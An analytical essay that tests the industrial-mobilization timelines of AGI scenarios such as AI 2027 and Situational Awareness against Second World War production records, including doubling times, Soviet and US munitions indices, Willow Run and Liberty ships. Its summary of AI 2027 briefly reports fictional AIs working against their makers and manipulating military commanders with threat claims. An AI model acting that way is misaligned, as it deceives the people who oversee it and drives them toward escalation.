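# How fast could states mobilize industry after AGI? Scenario assumptions tested against the record

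## What the AGI scenarios assume governments will do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can do. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. With either, someone would still have to build the factories that make missiles or robots. Several widely read forecasts assume that within months of very capable AI arriving, governments would lift ordinary rules and steer industry to get these factories built.

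Industrial mobilization is the redirection of a country's factories, workers and materials to a goal set by the state. The usual example is the Second World War, when American car plants switched to making aircraft and tanks. A government can get new output by conversion, which means refitting an existing factory to make a different product. The factory keeps its building and power supply but gets new tooling. A government can also use a greenfield plant, a new factory on a new site, which normally needs several approvals before work can start. A permitting waiver suspends or shortens those approvals. A special economic zone (SEZ) is an area where a government applies lighter or different rules to attract or speed up industry.

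### The scenario in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is the fullest statement of these assumptions. It is a story that follows the arrival of superintelligence almost month by month from mid-2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced it, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text for general readers. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance. The plot centers on two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

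In AI 2027, the Chinese government begins to nationalize AI research in mid-2026. It sets up a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends more than 80% of the country's new AI chips there. The American government is slower. In late 2026 the Defense Department is still buying AI services through its ordinary procurement process, which causes delays. The White House doesn't draw up emergency plans until August 2027, when AIs already dominate AI research. One plan relies on the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 US law that lets the President put defense orders first and pay to expand industrial capacity. The government would use it to take the datacenters of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%.

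In one of the two endings of "AI 2027", in November 2027, the President uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to shut down the AGI work of five companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede in a footnote that this would be a political and legal nightmare if the rival chief executives resisted. In the story, the President negotiates with them first, and they agree to bring no lawsuits and to accept token payments in return for places in the merged project. The law works fast because nobody contests it. It moves chips from some firms to another without adding to factory output, and the scenario gets its robots by other means.

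The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI that some researchers suspect of working against its makers. A vote to continue leads to the "race" ending, and a vote to pause and reassess leads to the "slowdown" ending. Both endings include an industrial mobilization.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has a system by February 2028 that is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The system sets out options for the President, who chooses to race China instead of holding back or making a deal. That month, both countries announce special economic zones where a robot economy can grow without the usual bureaucratic restrictions. By May the zones are running, mostly as factories for robots and specialized industrial machinery, and the Pentagon has priority access to the robots.

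The race ending starts with more capable AI and a military scare. By mid-2028, OpenBrain's Agent-5 is far beyond any human expert. It persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both governments create networks of zones where AI acts as central planner. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI work in the zones for very high pay, taking instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. This begins what the literature calls an industrial explosion, in which AI-run factories and robots build more of themselves at an accelerating pace.

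| | Slowdown ending | Race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | December 2027 |
| Special economic zones | Announced February 2028, running by May | Created in 2028 |
| A million robots a month | Projected for mid-2028 | Reached by the end of 2028 |
| US–China agreement | July 2028 | 2029 |

In *AI 2027*, the slowdown ending reaches its robot-production date half a year before the race ending, although its superintelligence arrives four months later. The team wrote the slowdown ending second, from the same premises, so the difference probably means they are not firmly committed to these dates. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's summary, has most of the economy automated by about 2029 but hedges on whether the team really expects events to move that fast.

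### Car factories and the fivefold speed-up

The slowdown ending gives the most detail on where the robots come from. The United States builds about a million cars a month. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, sets out to buy 10% of the country's car factories and convert them, which might yield 100,000 robots a month. A fraction of one percent of the company's equity would cover the price, and the factory owners are eager for a share in the profits. The government backs the purchase, which is a weaker intervention than a wartime order to stop making cars.

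The million a month is the total for humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialized assembly-line equipment. At one robot per car, the converted tenth of the US car industry would supply 100,000 a month, so a million would take capacity equal to the whole industry. That total is not absurd, since many of the machines may be smaller and simpler than a car and some of the plants may be outside the United States, but the text accounts for only the first 100,000.

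Kokotajlo and colleagues know that this is faster than anything in the historical record. They model it on the conversion of civilian industry in the Second World War but assume it happens about five times as fast, so each year of wartime conversion takes a little over ten weeks in their scenario.

The scenario's reason is that superintelligent AIs manage the process at every level. They talk to each worker by phone, watch through cameras and explain which piece to install where. Other copies stay in contact with every supplier and potential supplier, tracking the location and progress of each part. As a precedent, the scenario cites a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built the Colossus datacenter in about a tenth of the normal time, but says it discounts this heavily.

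The strength of this argument depends on what slows a conversion down. Better direction would remove much of the delay when a plant stands idle because a foreman misread a drawing or nobody noticed in time that a supplier was running late. It would help less when the plant is waiting for a machine tool that another factory has yet to make. The scenario partly reflects this limit. Design proceeds at superhuman speed, but physical work is the bottleneck because firms must still buy and assemble equipment and then make and transport the robots. The scenario also assumes a head start, with several technology companies, including Tesla, already owning large robot fleets and the factories to make them by 2027.

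The fivefold figure is meant to account for such bottlenecks already. The authors call it a reasonable guess for a conversion run by a million superintelligences, but say they are very uncertain about it. They do not derive it from a model or from the history of particular plants, and they do not say how long the wartime conversions took. Testing the claim therefore requires finding that baseline in the production record.

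In the story, the public is hostile to AI in the autumn of 2027. After a leak in October, Congress issues subpoenas, many legislators call stopping AI their top priority, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In the slowdown ending, voters still mostly want AI development to stop in March 2028, a month after the two governments announce the zones. The zones go ahead anyway, and the public mood improves only with the treaty in July. In the race ending, the mood has already improved by the end of 2027, before any zones exist. Neither ending includes a congressional vote or a court case over the zones. Some bureaucracy survives. In the race ending, new medicines still go through the Food and Drug Administration at a pace that is "excruciatingly slow", though faster than ever before. The scenario thus assumes that governments exempt the factories that matter for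 the arms race and that the exemption holds, not that regulation collapses in general.

### The government project in *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at an AI lab, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027*. His political forecast is more direct, and he says much less about factories. In the chapter *The Project*, he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, officials in Washington grow somber around 2026 or 2027 as they begin to grasp what is coming. The leading AI companies then merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort, and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster goes up in record time.

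Aschenbrenner expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to nationalization, perhaps a joint venture between cloud providers, AI labs and the government. He presents this as a prediction of what will happen whether or not anyone likes it, though he also argues at length that it is the only sane course. Industry would have to build much more than datacenters, because he thinks the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s and the armed forces would have to replace all of it within years.

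He draws on history to argue that governments can turn this sharply. He writes that the United States looked asleep before the Second World War and again in late February 2020, when the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10% of GDP. He expects AI to follow the same course, with a long period of disbelief, then a threat too close to ignore, then a late, crude but very large response.

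The Covid case is good evidence of how fast Congress can approve spending in a crisis, but much weaker evidence of how fast a state can mobilize industry, because closing businesses and sending out payments do not require building factories.

Aschenbrenner's other precedent, the atomic bomb, is closer to the AGI case, and the government's response was much slower. Einstein's letter reached the President in 1939. The government formed an advisory committee, and little happened. Enrico Fermi waited months to receive $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Full commitment came about two years after the first warning, with a world war already under way. Aschenbrenner tells this history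 himself and expects the government to be just as late and clumsy with AI. He forecasts a fast response once a consensus exists, but leaves open how long the consensus will take to form.

The series also has a chapter on power and permitting. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how the predictions had fared by May 2026, Aschenbrenner named electricity, not chips, as the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output at a given moment. He argued that abundant American natural gas was the only way to power the trillion-dollar cluster, despite the climate pledges of the largest cloud companies. Dubach judges that this framing later became industry consensus, but his figures suggest that a rapid buildout would be difficult. Lead times for the largest gas turbines had reached six years, and manufacturers had sold out through 2027, so a government could waive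 a gas plant's permits and still wait years for the turbine.

### How the dates have moved

The title of *AI 2027* has misled some readers about when its authors expected AGI. Since November 2025, the web edition of the AI Futures Project's scenario has carried a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when it was published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario places a superhuman coder in March 2027, but co-author Eli Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030.

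The AI Futures Project now forecasts a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder, defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The second-quarter update, published later in 2026, moved the estimates slightly earlier again. It also graded the original scenario and found that reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%. A third forecaster in the group is less sure and gives it only a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030.

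In the race ending, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. A member of the AI Futures Project, commenting on its current model, puts the gap between Automated Coder and superintelligence at one year on Kokotajlo's parameters, or 1.75 years if the only change is slower improvement in the AIs' research judgment. Counting from mid-2028, superintelligence would arrive between mid-2029 and early 2030, though adding medians is crude. That fits the group's next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), in which superintelligence would have come in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments had not stepped in. The mobilization that *AI 2027* places in early 2028 would then start one or two years later.

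*AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction, in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The special economic zones return with the opposite purpose. Governments confine AI-run industry to them so that they can monitor it, and cap the growth of robot and computer production at fourfold a year. Even under this plan, Rodriguez and Cox report, the economy roughly doubles every year. The forecast dates for AI have moved, but industry is still expected to grow at an unprecedented rate once the AI exists.

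The grading exercise also covers governments, where the scenario has done worse. The AI Futures Project says its biggest predictive error was about public salience, or how prominent AI is in people's minds, though it suspects it chose a poor survey question to measure this. It also marks the mid-2026 chapter on China as more of a miss. The chapter's technical details have held up, with Chinese models about seven months behind the American leaders, against six in the story. But the group has seen no sign that Beijing has consolidated its AI companies or given overriding priority to acquiring computing power. Two misses are a small sample, and the second may only be late, but the one large act of state direction that the scenario dated before the end of 2026 has not happened on schedule.

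The second-quarter update also changed the group's forecasts, which now describe what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The forecasts don't include a probability that governments will not intervene.

### Five claims to test

The scenarios describe mobilization mainly as a series of intervals, the months from capable AI to a government's decision and from that decision to output. Past cases can test those intervals whatever year AGI arrives, so a later arrival date would neither support nor refute the scenarios' view of mobilization. Each step also depends on the one before it. A government might decide in a week and then wait two years for machine tools, which would still make the million robots late.

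1. The political decision comes within weeks or months. In the slowdown ending the zones follow in the same month as AI that outperforms human experts; in the race ending they follow superintelligence within the year. Aschenbrenner's Covid example supports an interval of weeks, and his Manhattan Project example one of about two years.

2. Law does not delay the decision. In *AI 2027* the President can use the DPA against five large companies because they agree not to sue, and the zones open without any reported litigation or new statute. The claim fails if existing emergency powers do not cover such acts, or if courts and legislatures have usually held up comparable ones.

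3. Zones produce within about three months. The story has them announced in February 2028 and turning out robots and machinery by May. Converted plants might plausibly meet that schedule. Greenfield plants would have to go from bare ground to production in the same time.

4. Conversion beats the wartime record fivefold. This is the most exact of the claims and the one with the least behind it. Testing it takes two things: the actual wartime conversion times, and an estimate of how much of that time went on problems that better direction could have solved.

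5. The United States and China move at similar speed. Both endings have the two countries creating their zones at about the same time, although the American side holds most of the world's AI computing power and, in the slowdown ending, is using cyberattacks to slow Chinese AI progress by 40%. The dates make no allowance for differences in the two countries' laws or in what their factories already make, and either could put one country well ahead.

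## How mobilization speed is measured

In *AI 2027*, factories convert about five times as fast as they did in the Second World War. Testing that requires deciding what to time and what to count, and those choices can change the answer a great deal. Three series compiled in Harrison (1989), *The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937-1944*, cover the same Soviet tanks but show production rising threefold, tenfold and seventeenfold between 1940 and 1944.

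### From decision to output

The decision-to-output lag is the time from a government's decision to a stated level of production. That level might be the first unit, the planned rate, or the peak rate. A factory can deliver its first tank long before it delivers a hundred a month, so a figure for the lag means little without the level it refers to.

American planners between the world wars expected mobilization to take 18 months. A study by CSBA, a Washington defense think tank, found that many items took two to three years to reach full production. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* puts the peak of American munitions output in late 1943 and early 1944. That is about two years after Pearl Harbor, but three and a half years after the fall of France in June 1940, when American rearmament began in earnest.

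A late starting date also leaves out earlier preparation. Winchester judged that its pre-war work on the M1 rifle saved a full year when it had to expand production. Measuring from Pearl Harbor attributes that saving to wartime speed. *AI 2027* gives its robot makers a similar head start, so the fair comparison is with wartime plants that already had some experience with the weapon they were producing.

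The lag also depends on how much output the government wants. In Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026), the defense analyst Mark Cancian says that rebuilding US missile stocks after the war with Iran would take up to 12 months for some types and four or five years for others. He says existing plants can supply part of the increase, but the highest production rates require new plants.

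### Multipliers and doubling times

The annual production multiplier, m, is one year's output divided by the previous year's. If output grows at a steady percentage rate, the multiplier converts directly into a doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln m

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A multiplier of 2 gives a doubling time of 12 months, a multiplier of 4 gives 6 months, and a multiplier of 1.4 gives about 25 months. For a rise over some other period, the doubling time is the period divided by the number of doublings, which is ln(rise) / ln 2.

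Multipliers are easy to misread as speeds. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, puts the multiplier for American fighter planes at 1.25 before the wartime surge in demand and 2.8 after it. The report divides the second figure by the first and calls the result an acceleration of about 2.2 times. But the doubling time fell from 37 months to 8, which is more than four times as fast. The 2.2 and the fivefold claim in *AI 2027* are different quantities, so they shouldn't be compared directly.

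If "five times as fast" means the same growth in a fifth of the time, the fighter planes' doubling time would fall from 8.1 months to 1.6. The annual multiplier would then be 2.8 to the fifth power, or about 172. Multiplying 2.8 by five instead gives 14, less than a tenth of that.

Growth rates can also mislead when output starts from a tiny base. Humanoid robot output doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, but had reached only about 16,000 a year. Denain and Rivière point out that going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and that most of today's buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. If the trend continued, output would reach about 75 million a year by 2031, a figure they treat as highly speculative. Similarly, American synthetic rubber had a wartime annual multiplier of 4.65, higher than for tanks or fighters,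 yet the industry took four years to build from almost nothing.

A doubling time also implies smooth growth, which conversion seldom produces. A car plant that closes for refitting makes nothing for months, then starts making the new product. A correct average growth rate can therefore still give a poor estimate of how many units will exist halfway through.

### Counting weapons

Simple counts of weapons treat a light tank and a heavy one as equal. Spending totals avoid that problem, but they are distorted when prices change. The official Soviet munitions index, which Soviet writers relied on for decades, showed output rising 2.5-fold between 1940 and 1944. Harrison found that it almost exactly tracked military spending at current prices, which were falling quickly as factories moved to mass production. A T-34, the standard medium tank, cost 269,500 roubles in 1941 and 135,000 in 1943, so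 the same spending bought twice as many.

Harrison's remedy was to multiply the number of each type of weapon by that type's price in one fixed year and add up the results. A heavy tank then counts for more than a light one, and falling prices no longer hide rising output. Measured this way, Soviet munitions output rose between 4.0- and 4.35-fold. The effect on tanks was larger because factories had also shifted from light models to medium and heavy ones.

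| Soviet tank output, 1940–44 | Rise | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Official index | 3-fold | 31 months |
| Number of vehicles | 10-fold | 14 months |
| Value at constant prices | 17-fold | 12 months |

Measured growth also depends on which year's prices are used. Weapons whose output grows fastest often become cheaper fastest, so early prices give them more weight and make total growth look faster. The effect was small in the Soviet case, where the rise was 4.35-fold at 1941 prices and 4.0-fold at 1944 prices. It could be much larger for robots if their prices collapsed as output grew.

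Harrison could not fully adjust his index for quality. It captures a shift from light tanks to heavy ones but misses improvements within a type. He therefore treats his figures as a lower bound on true growth, and says he found no better method in other countries' statistics.

The choice of starting year affects the total growth multiple more than the growth rate. Soviet munitions output in 1944 was about four times the 1940 level but about ten times the 1937 level. Both imply a doubling time of roughly two years, so the tenfold figure is larger because it covers a longer period. Average rates also understate growth in the best years, such as between 1941 and 1942, when output nearly doubled.

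Comparing countries requires a common set of prices. In 1946 Raymond Goldsmith, who had worked at the US War Production Board, valued the munitions of all the main belligerents at 1944 American prices. Harrison (1988), *Resource mobilization for World War II*, reproduces his results. They show American output rising 9.3-fold, from $4.5 billion in 1941 to $42 billion in 1944, while the American series in Harrison's 1989 paper rises 6.7-fold over the same years. The doubling times are 11 and 13 months respectively, close enough that either series can be used to test a claim of a fivefold speed-up.

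### Shares of the economy

The war production share is the part of national output that goes to war goods or military spending. It measures how much of an economy a government has redirected, but its definition can vary between countries. The historian Berenice Carroll put Britain's share at 64% in 1942, compared with an American peak of 42%. Harrison pointed out that the British figure used national income net of depreciation and indirect taxes, while the American one used gross national product (GNP). In the American accounts, the difference between those two measures alone was more than a fifth of GNP. Such comparisons also counted Lend-Lease supplies twice, once as American spending and again as spending by the ally that received them.

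Harrison separates the resources a country used for war from those it financed itself. In 1943 Britain used 57% of its national income for war and the United States 47%. The war resources each country financed itself came to 47% of national income in Britain and 53% in the United States. Britain had therefore mobilized more by the first measure, and the United States by the second.

Devoting a high share of national income to war does not always mean producing many weapons. Germany used 69% of its national income for war in 1942 and the United States used 36%, yet by Goldsmith's estimate the United States made more than twice as many munitions by value. The American economy was much larger, and Germany spent more on soldiers' pay relative to equipment.

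*Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses the same measure, military spending as a share of GDP, which it puts at 39.6% in Ukraine, 7.5% in Russia and 3.1% in the United States. It warns that Russia's figure is probably too low, because state-directed bank loans to arms makers fall outside the defense budget, and that China's 1.7% is a significant understatement. Spending can also rise years before output does. American munitions contracts have risen 330% since fiscal year 2010, yet manufacturing lead times for seven important munitions are still between 25 and 51 months.

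GDP is hard to interpret in wartime. The economic historian Robert Higgs argues that once a government controls prices and bans the production of many consumer goods, prices no longer show what anything is worth, so adding up output at those prices has little meaning. Estimates of American real output in 1944 vary widely. With 1939 set at 100, the Commerce Department put it at 173 in one version and 193 in a later one. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, calculated a figure of 122 by counting only consumer goods and additions to capital. Removing all military spending leaves 105.

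Defenders of the standard figures reply that the figures can still track production even if they are a poor guide to living standards. Kuznets himself thought that war output belonged in the total during a war for survival, because victory was then at least as important a purpose as consumer welfare. For the study of mobilization, the defenders have the better case, since the lowest estimates exclude the goods that factories had switched to making. But Higgs's objection to the prices still holds, and it is a reason to prefer weapon counts or fixed-price indices to GDP. Prices distorted the war share less. Harrison puts the American share in 1944 at 41.9% of GNP at current prices and 39.9% at constant prices.

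Output can rise while productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, falls. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) describes the work of the economic historian Alexander Field, who accepts that American manufacturing output rose substantially during the war but finds that productivity declined between 1941 and 1948. A government in a hurry may accept lower productivity, but it must then find the extra workers and machines.

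### Capacity

Capacity measures estimate how much factories could make, which may be far from what they actually make. The simplest measure uses floor space. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid robot factory could produce about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to the figure for car plants. They base this on 60% of the 10,000 humanoids a year that the robot maker Agility hopes to produce at its RoboFab plant. RoboFab currently makes between 150 and 500 a year, so the capacity estimate is 12 to 40 times the plant's actual output.

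A count of machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts, comes closer to measuring what limits many factories, but it leaves out how long the machines run. A plant working one eight-hour shift five days a week uses its tools for 40 of 168 hours. With enough workers and materials, it could raise output severalfold without new machines, which is one reason early wartime gains can be easier than later ones.

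Defense planners allow for this by using a surge rate, the most that existing plants could produce. *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, 2020) uses this rate and the normal "1-8-5" rate (one eight-hour shift, five days a week) to calculate how long industry would take to replace the military's whole inventory. Breaking Defense's *US War Surge Production Too Slow, CSIS Finds* (2021) reports that the average replacement time rose from 6.6 years in 1999 to 8.4 years in 2020. A larger inventory takes longer to replace even if the factories are no slower. The measure also relies on production data for existing weapons programs, so it does not include what a converted car plant might add.

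Comparisons between whole countries depend on the exchange rate used. The United States has the larger economy at market rates. *21st Century Industrial Base for National Defense* (2025), a report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, adjusts for China's lower prices and finds the Chinese economy 25% larger. Manufacturing's share of the economy is also at least twice as large in China as in the United States, so the board puts China's manufacturing economy at more than 2.5 times the American one. This figure is a useful indication of scale, but it includes furniture and clothing as well as motors and machine tools.

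### A million robots a month

The robot target in *AI 2027* shows how much these choices matter. The target is a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. The slowdown ending allows about five months to reach that rate, counting from the announcement of the zones, and the race ending allows up to twelve months.

The table compares the target with Denain and Rivière's estimates of world output in 2025 and with a projected base for the end of 2027. By then, they expect output of about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds (four-legged robots) a year. Extending the slow trend in robotic arms adds about 700,000 arms a year.

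| What counts as a robot | Starting output per year | Rise needed | Doublings | Doubling time over 5 months | Doubling time over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, 2025 | 16,000 | 750-fold | 9.6 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months |
| Humanoids, end of 2027 | 200,000 | 60-fold | 5.9 | 0.8 months | 2.0 months |
| Humanoids, quadrupeds and arms, 2025 | 667,000 | 18-fold | 4.2 | 1.2 months | 2.9 months |
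| Humanoids, quadrupeds and arms, end of 2027 | 1.4 million | 9-fold | 3.1 | 1.6 months | 3.9 months |
| All of these plus drones and wheeled robots, 2025 | 50 million | None | None | None | None |

If drones and wheeled robots count, the world already makes four times the target. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so this output is not evidence that the scenario has come true.

*AI 2027* supports a broad reading of its total, though not that broad. The total is not limited to humanoids, and Kokotajlo and colleagues add that many of the new robots cannot move and are really new kinds of machine tool, so humanoids alone are too narrow a base. The three-type base is closer, but it leaves out vehicles and most factory machinery. The robots that replace today's models would presumably also be more capable and perhaps harder to make, and a count of units does not measure either difference.

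From the three-type base for the end of 2027, the slowdown ending requires a doubling time of 1.6 months. That is five times the wartime speed of fighter production, so on this reading the robot target and the conversion claim are consistent. The race ending allows a full year and would require only about twice the wartime speed. If the target covered only humanoids, the slowdown ending would require roughly ten times the wartime speed from the 2027 base and fifteen times from the 2025 base.

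These figures spread the growth evenly over the period. In the slowdown ending, the zones are not running until May, so if they produce little before then, most of the ninefold rise has to happen in about two months, with output doubling every three weeks.

Robots building more robots could not account for such rates either. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a fully self-sufficient robot economy in the zones would take about a year to double, and that trade with the human economy would shorten this. For output to double every few weeks or months, the zones have to draw mainly on existing factories, parts and workers, and that growth can last only until they have absorbed all they can use.

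## Production records: the United States from 1940 to 1944

The American mobilization of 1940 to 1944 is a baseline for testing the fivefold speed-up in *AI 2027*. Its length depends on whether it is counted from May 1940, when President Roosevelt called for a huge increase in aircraft production, or from December 1941, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

### From foreign orders to the last civilian car

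Britain and France paid for the first expansion of American warplane capacity. Roosevelt (1940), in *Address Delivered by President Roosevelt to the Congress, May 16, 1940*, credited foreign orders with most of the past year's increase, from about 6,000 planes a year to more than twice that. Speaking six days after Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, he asked for the capacity to build at least 50,000 planes a year, and for $1.18 billion in new money and contracting authority. American factories had built 1,800 military planes in 1938, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Corps Expands*.

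Orders lagged behind the target. Time's *Army & Navy* column reported that the Air Corps's own program was still limited to 8,066 planes by mid-1941. The Senate told the Army to spend $103 million on aircraft that it hadn't requested and couldn't use as it was then organized.

Nobody had clear charge of production either. Roosevelt resisted naming a single chief, and set up a series of agencies whose powers overlapped.

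| Date | Agency | Role |
|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | War Resources Board | Drew up a mobilization plan; dissolved in November |
| May 1940 | National Defense Advisory Commission | Advised on contracts and policy |
| January 1941 | Office of Production Management | Surveyed industry and restricted some materials |
| August 1941 | Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | Divided materials between military and civilian users |
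| January 1942 | War Production Board | Directed procurement and production |
| May 1943 | Office of War Mobilization | Settled disputes between all the others |

The Advisory Commission knew that the Army would want many tanks, but nobody told it which kind. General Motors president William Knudsen and union leader Sidney Hillman jointly headed the Office of Production Management, which had no control over civilian production. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran a separate price and civilian supply office, ordered car makers to cut back. The Office of Production Management objected, and Roosevelt gave it Henderson's powers over civilian supply.

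With the public still divided about the war, the government was slow to limit civilian industry. In October 1941 it stopped nonessential construction and banned copper from almost all civilian products. A month after Pearl Harbor, Knudsen was still asking car makers whether they could make machine guns, or knew anyone who could. The War Production Board, under the Sears executive Donald Nelson, then ended civilian car production. The last car left the line on 10 February 1942, nine weeks after Pearl Harbor and almost 21 months after Roosevelt's speech.

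### What the factories produced

The official counts in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* combine the second half of 1940 with 1941. The Maritime Commission was the agency that ordered merchant ships, and Liberty ships were cargo vessels built to one standard design.

| Output | July 1940–Dec. 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 23,240 | 47,836 | 85,898 | 96,318 |
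| Airframe weight, million pounds | 95 | 276 | 655 | 962 |
| Tanks | 4,203 | 23,884 | 29,497 | 17,565 |
| Maritime Commission ships | 136 | 760 | 1,949 | 1,786 |
| Liberty ships (included above) | 7 | 597 | 1,238 | 722 |

*U.S. arms production*, an unofficial tally, gives separate tank output figures for 1940 (331) and 1941 (4,052). Output fell in 1944, partly because the Army needed fewer tanks and partly because design changes slowed the plants.

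The aircraft count understates the growth. Nearly half the planes built through the end of 1941 were trainers, compared with 8% in 1944, and the average airframe weight rose from about 4,100 pounds to 10,000.

*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) gives annual totals for all munitions at 1943 prices and an estimate of the war production share.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
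|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions, $ billion | 2.8 | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| Military spending, % of GDP | 2.2 | 9.3 | 29.8 | 42.1 | 44.7 |

The annual production multiplier was 3.7 in 1942, 1.8 in 1943 and 1.1 in 1944. Output doubled in about six months at the 1942 rate and 14 months at the 1943 rate. The average monthly gain in the official munitions index rose nearly sevenfold in January 1942, then held at about that level until the end of 1943. Percentage growth slowed because output was rising by a similar amount each month, so each doubling took longer than the last. A forecast that assumed the 1942 doubling time would last even one more year would have been far too high.

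Forecasts made in 1940 were too low. Theodore Wright, an engineer and vice president at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, estimated that summer that the industry could reach 24,000 planes a year by January 1943 and 36,000 by the spring of 1944. Time's *Army & Navy* column said he was no wishful optimist. The industry's output in 1942 was already twice the annual rate he had forecast for January 1943. People who knew the factories well had underestimated what they could do, and present-day estimates for robots could also be too low.

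American industry took longer to scale up products that were less like what it already made. In 1942, output of tanks and trucks was 75% of its peak annual level, compared with 53% for ships, 38% for aircraft and 3% for synthetic rubber. Trucks could be built on existing civilian production lines, which is also why Landon-Lane and Rockoff find no jump in vehicle output at the time of Pearl Harbor.

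### Two starting dates

| Milestone | Months from May 1940 | Months from Pearl Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian car production ends, February 1942 | 21 | 2 |
| Aircraft output reaches 50,000 a year, about August 1942 | 27 | 8 |
| Most munitions peak, late 1943 | 42 | 24 |
| Aircraft output peaks, March 1944 | 46 | 27 |

The August 1942 date assumes that aircraft output rose steadily through the year.

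Most of the factories that met the US aircraft target were under way before Pearl Harbor. Counting from the attack, which gives eight months to reach the target and two years to reach full output, therefore probably understates how long a committed government would need. Spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942. It began to fall after the third quarter of that year, a little over a year before munitions output peaked. *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition*, a recent paper on defense planning, puts the start of industrial mobilization 18 to 24 months before the United States entered the war.

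The decision-to-output lag counted from May 1940 includes all that preparation, but also months when the government was holding back. Car makers used steel for civilian models throughout 1941, and five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of that year. A government fully committed from the start would presumably have needed less than 42 months. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that much of the delay was the time it takes to build plants, which no agency could have removed. Starting from little and with full commitment, American industry would therefore have needed between 24 and 42 months.

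A fivefold speed-up would cut 24 months to just under five and 42 months to more than eight. The five months in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* therefore fit a fivefold speed-up only if robot makers in early 2028 are as well prepared as American arms makers were at the time of Pearl Harbor, with their main plants already built or under construction. The scenario gives robot makers a head start but doesn't quantify it.

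### Willow Run, Liberty ships and synthetic rubber

Ford, the country's most famous mass producer, broke ground on Willow Run, a greenfield plant near Detroit, in the spring of 1941. The plant was built to make the B-24, a four-engine bomber, on an assembly line about a mile long. The first complete bomber came off the line in September 1942, roughly 17 months later. Ford didn't reach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944, about three years after breaking ground.

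Most of those three years passed after the building was up. Ford had to make the dies and fixtures that shaped and held each part, and alter them whenever the Army changed the design. It also had to find tens of thousands of workers for a site with too little housing. National output of this class of bomber rose similarly, from 2,576 in 1942 to 9,393 in 1943 and 14,884 in 1944. At five times the speed, a plant like Willow Run would deliver its first unit in three and a half months and reach its planned rate in about seven. The zones in *AI 2027* could then open within three months, as they do in the story, but new plants inside them would not yet be producing much.

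Liberty ships are the best-known case of falling build times. The first took about eight months from keel laying to delivery at the end of 1941. By 1943 a typical ship took about six weeks. In November 1942 one yard launched a hull in under five days, but that was a publicity exercise with most of the ship prefabricated, so it is a poor indicator of the average.

Output per hour of labor fell at first, because the yards were full of beginners and unfinished ships, then climbed steadily from late 1942. Economists studying the yards' records attribute most of the rise to long production runs of one design. In a similar study of destroyers, former shipyard workers described standard templates for cutting parts.

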